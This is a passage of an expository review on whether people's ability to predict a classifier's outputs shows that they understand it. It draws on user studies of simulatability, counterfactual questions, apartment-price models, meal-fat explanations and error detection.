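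Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning affect later ones. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the removed one. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the influential sentence out of four, for 50 such cases.

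People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 50%. The most popular choice was right in only about 40% of cases. In one example, a model was working out how far a man named James runs in a week and wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that led it to write this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to plan its next step instead. The more obvious choice was an earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres.

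People's accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek R1 and 21% for Qwen3-32B, and the Qwen result was worse than guessing. They chose the wrong sentences because they relied on their own ideas about how the text fitted together.

This task is harder than predicting a model's answer, and people can succeed at one without succeeding at the other. Removing "let me break this down" changes the next sentence but may not change the final answer. The problems were easy enough that both models solved all of them, so a reader could predict the answer to a similar problem by following the arithmetic, without knowing which sentences the model had depended on.

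## Does predicting a classifier amount to understanding it?

Someone who can predict a classifier's outputs on varied new inputs probably knows a good deal about how those outputs depend on the inputs. They may still not know why the classifier works that way or be able to tell when it is wrong.

Those who equate prediction with understanding argue that knowing a rule means being able to apply it to new cases. A loan officer who can recite the bank's rule about income and debts but can't predict the classifier's decision on the next applicant has memorised the rule without understanding it. Colin and colleagues say people understand a model's rules if they "can use those inferred rules to correctly predict its output". They think this is why people usually find classifiers that add up a few weighted features easy to understand. They also cite psychology research according to which explanations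 help people learn rules that apply to new cases.

### Good predictions without understanding

Participants can predict well from memory, from surface patterns or by giving the true label. New inputs, balanced samples and no-explanation baselines rule out much of this, but surface patterns are hard to exclude. Suppose the applicants a bank's classifier refuses are nearly all tenants, and those it accepts are nearly all homeowners. A participant who predicts "refuse" for every tenant will do well on new applicants, even if the classifier ignores housing. Her rule will fail only if the test includes unusual applicants, such as a tenant with a high income and no debts, or asks what would happen if an applicant bought a house. Unusual inputs and counterfactual questions are therefore a stricter test than forward prediction on ordinary cases.

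Even a person who passes the stricter test may not know why the classifier follows its rule. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. In the data, asthma patients had died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Someone could learn this rule and predict the model's outputs perfectly, yet not realise that hospitals would endanger asthma patients by using the model to decide who needs urgent care.

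People can also calculate an output without learning what it depends on. In the worksheet experiment by Slack and colleagues, 556 people correctly calculated a small neural network's output, but only 337 of them (61%) also correctly predicted the output after a small change to the input. Guessing would have been right half the time. For decision trees, 594 of the 717 people who calculated the output correctly (83%) also predicted the new one. A tree shows which condition sends an input down which branch, but people can complete a worksheet of multiplications line by line without understanding how the input affects the output.

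### Understanding without good predictions

People can also understand a classifier without being able to predict its output. A program that labels numbers "prime" or "not prime" follows a rule that many schoolchildren can state, but few adults could predict its output for a 12-digit number without a calculator. They would fail because of the arithmetic, even though they know exactly what the program does.

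The amount of work can vary even within one model. Slack and colleagues show a decision tree that needs 17 operations for one input and 32 for another, so a person might predict its output easily for the first and lose track on the second. Their results suggested that people struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. But the only models in the study that needed that many were neural networks, so the difficulty could also have come from the type of model. Some researchers keep the model small enough for people to work through. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, uses Lipton's strict definition of simulatability and limits the depth of its decision trees.

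In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much effort it takes to use an explanation. Participants had a complete set of rules on screen, so they had nothing to learn or remember. Because the rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, prior knowledge didn't help. One rule, for example, recommended certain foods for an alien that was calm, or that was nodding on a sunny day.

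For each question, participants predicted a recommendation, checked a given one against the rules, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation suited it. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the results of 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions. The table shows how changes to the rules affected the time people took to answer correctly. The ranges cover the meal and medicine versions.

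| Change to the rules | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept, meaning a combination of conditions used several times | About 6 seconds |
| Defining the concepts separately by name instead of writing them out each time | 8 to 13 seconds |
| Repeating a condition in one more line | 1 to 2 seconds (not significant) |

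Extra lines and items had significant effects in only one of the two versions. Named concepts slowed people down, although Lage and colleagues had expected them to save time by making the rules shorter. Having to look up a definition first may have made the rules harder to scan.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but the kind of question did. Counterfactual questions generally took longer than forward prediction, and people got more of them wrong. The odds of a correct answer were between 31% and 82% lower, depending on the experiment. At those odds, someone who gets 90% of forward predictions right would get between 62% and 86% of counterfactual questions right. Guessing cannot explain the gap, because counterfactual questions had only two possible answers, fewer than forward prediction, and so were easier to guess. Participants had equally complete rules for both,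 so the gap probably comes from the extra work of applying them to two versions of the same case.

Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed and kept only those who could already do the task. With a time limit or less careful participants, people might have made errors instead of taking longer. A low prediction score can therefore mean that an explanation is slow to use, even if people understand it. Recording response times helps to distinguish slowness from a lack of understanding, and so does letting participants use a calculator when the arithmetic is hard.

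### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

A loan officer wants to understand the classifier partly so she can overrule it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model more easily are also better at correcting its mistakes. Its four experiments had 3,800 participants and used a model that estimates New York apartment prices, so the output was a number instead of a label.

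Everyone who worked with the model saw the same apartments and the same estimates. The model used either two features or eight, and its calculation was either visible or hidden. The two-feature version was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments and then worked through 12 new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's price estimate, saw its actual estimate, and then gave their own. A separate group had no model and only estimated prices.

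People who could see the two-feature calculation predicted the model best, as expected. People who could see all eight weights predicted it worst, worse even than those who saw no calculation. On ordinary apartments, the group that predicted best followed the model's estimates no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. Following the estimates would have helped, since the model was more accurate on average than the people using it.

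The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it at about $1.5 million because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the calculation corrected this inflated estimate less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The visible numbers may have distracted people from the odd layout. People may also have stayed close to their earlier guesses of the model's estimate. Those who saw the simple calculation could predict the model's high estimate, and that figure may have raised their own valuation. Those who saw no calculation seem to have assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. They guessed too low an estimate for the model, which may have led them to a more sensible price.

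In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and a visible calculation no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. The fourth, with 800 people, left out the task of predicting the model's output. People who could see the calculation were again worse at correcting mistakes, so the influence of earlier guesses cannot be the whole explanation. When a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

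These experiments compare groups, so they don't show that the individuals who predicted the model best were the worst at correcting it. The groups with a visible calculation included both the best and the worst predictors, which suggests that the display, not skill at prediction, made people worse at correcting the model. Knowing how the model worked could also help people find its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They found this mistake because they were looking for one, while their participants were estimating prices.

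### Predicting a system and deciding with its help

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a prediction task with a decision task. Both used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI system that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. The system was right 75% of the time. For half of the photographs, the explanation people saw was a set of four similar meals, and for the other half it was a list of the main ingredients the system had recognised.

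In the prediction task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and said what the system would decide. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Accuracy was 74% among the 65 who had the system's recommendation and an explanation, 68% among the 19 who had only the recommendation, and 46% among the 18 who had no help, so explanations improved decisions overall. The table compares the two kinds of explanation.

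| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all photographs | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Correct decisions when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people in the prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people in the decision task | 37% | 63% |

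Results on the prediction task did not indicate that similar meals would help people catch more of the system's mistakes. They also incorrectly predicted which explanations people would prefer when making decisions.

The evidence against prediction tests is weaker than it first appears. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in either task. The difference in the decision task appeared only when the system was wrong, which happened about three times per person with each kind of explanation. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

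The prediction task was also unusual. Participants knew the true answer, so they could have scored 75% by always expecting the system to be right, which is more than they achieved. The researchers had scripted the system's answers, so there was no trained model whose rules people could learn. A test in which people study a real classifier and then predict its answers from memory might have matched the decisions better.

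Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ mainly in how much thought they demand. People have to study the explanations to predict what the system will recommend, but they can make a decision by accepting its recommendation. In the prediction task, people found ingredient lists more demanding than similar meals. In the decision task, they may have avoided this effort by trusting the system. When 11 other people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them think harder.

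### Three things to understand

"Understanding the classifier" can mean several things, and different tasks test different ones. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate three kinds of knowledge:

- **The task:** which label is right. A loan officer with this knowledge can tell who will repay.
- **The model's decision boundary:** which label the classifier gives. She can tell whom it will refuse.
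- **The model's errors:** where the two labels differ. She can tell whom it will wrongly refuse.

With two labels, anyone who knows two of these things about an applicant can work out the third.

Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that measured people's understanding, and they fitted every behavioural measure into this scheme. The table applies the scheme to the field's main tasks.

| Task | Knowledge it tests |
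|---|---|
| Forward prediction | The model's decision boundary |
| Counterfactual prediction, or editing an input to change its label | The model's decision boundary, close to one input |
| Naming the feature that matters most | The model's decision boundary, but only roughly |
| Error prediction, or accepting and rejecting outputs | The model's errors |
| Making decisions with the classifier's help, including the cooperative quiz | The task, and indirectly the model's errors |

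What people need to know about a classifier depends on their purpose. Loan officers and doctors mainly want to make the right decision. A refused applicant may want to know where the boundary lies and whether the refusal was a mistake. An auditor has to know the boundary and the errors to judge whether the classifier is legal.

Chen and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed only from the classifier can help readers who know nothing about the task to predict outputs they haven't seen, but not to find the right label or recognise an error once they know the output. The explanation contains only information from the classifier, and the output is already the classifier's best answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of an alien who can't read human language and sees "basketball" highlighted in an article labelled "sport". The alien can learn that the classifier connects the word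 with the label, but can't tell whether that connection is correct.

The proof assumes ideal readers who use all the information they get. It also seems to apply less well to confidence scores. If a classifier's confidence is reliable, even an ignorant reader can tell from a score of 55% that the output may well be wrong, although the score gives no reason to prefer another label.

Prior knowledge affected how often people agreed with a model in an experiment with 242 participants. They judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, using a made-up model's output and a note of the feature it had relied on. Some saw the person's age and education, and others saw the same information labelled "feature A" and "feature B". Participants agreed with the model 54% of the time when they knew what the features were and 71% when they did not. Of those who knew, 70 believed that education mattered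 more than age and that income rises with both. When the output fitted these beliefs, they accepted it 91% of the time if the model had relied on education and 84% if it had relied on age.

The study measured agreement instead of accuracy, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly test their proof. But it shows people using what they already know to judge an explanation, which the participants with the three-bathroom apartment failed to do. Most of them presumably knew that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment, but many needed a reminder to use that knowledge.

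### A claim that can be tested

Researchers who favour prediction tests can reply that a prediction can at least be proved wrong. Slack and colleagues asked for "concrete, falsifiable notions of interpretability" because papers often called a model interpretable without testing anyone's ability to use it. If a person says she understands the bank's classifier and then mispredicts half of its outputs, there is good reason to doubt her, whereas rating her own understanding as 6 out of 7 can't reveal that she is mistaken.

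The studies that criticise prediction tests don't support using ratings instead. In the decision task by Buçinca and colleagues, people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although they caught fewer mistakes with them. In the first apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people said they were more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but followed both equally closely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge models by what people can do with them and measure several abilities, because a change that improves one can harm another.

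Failing a prediction test is more informative than passing one, provided that the calculations were manageable and people had a fair chance to learn. Under those conditions, failure is strong evidence that the explanation did not teach people how the classifier behaves. People who score well may still have relied on a surface pattern, and they might not notice an error.

For some purposes, though, prediction is most of what a person needs. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a high score from a model that estimates the risk of reoffending. The lawyer may want to check that the score follows from the client's record and argue about how much it would change if one fact were different. Forward and counterfactual prediction test these skills. A judge deciding whether to rely on the score also needs to know when the model is likely to be wrong, which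 requires a different test.
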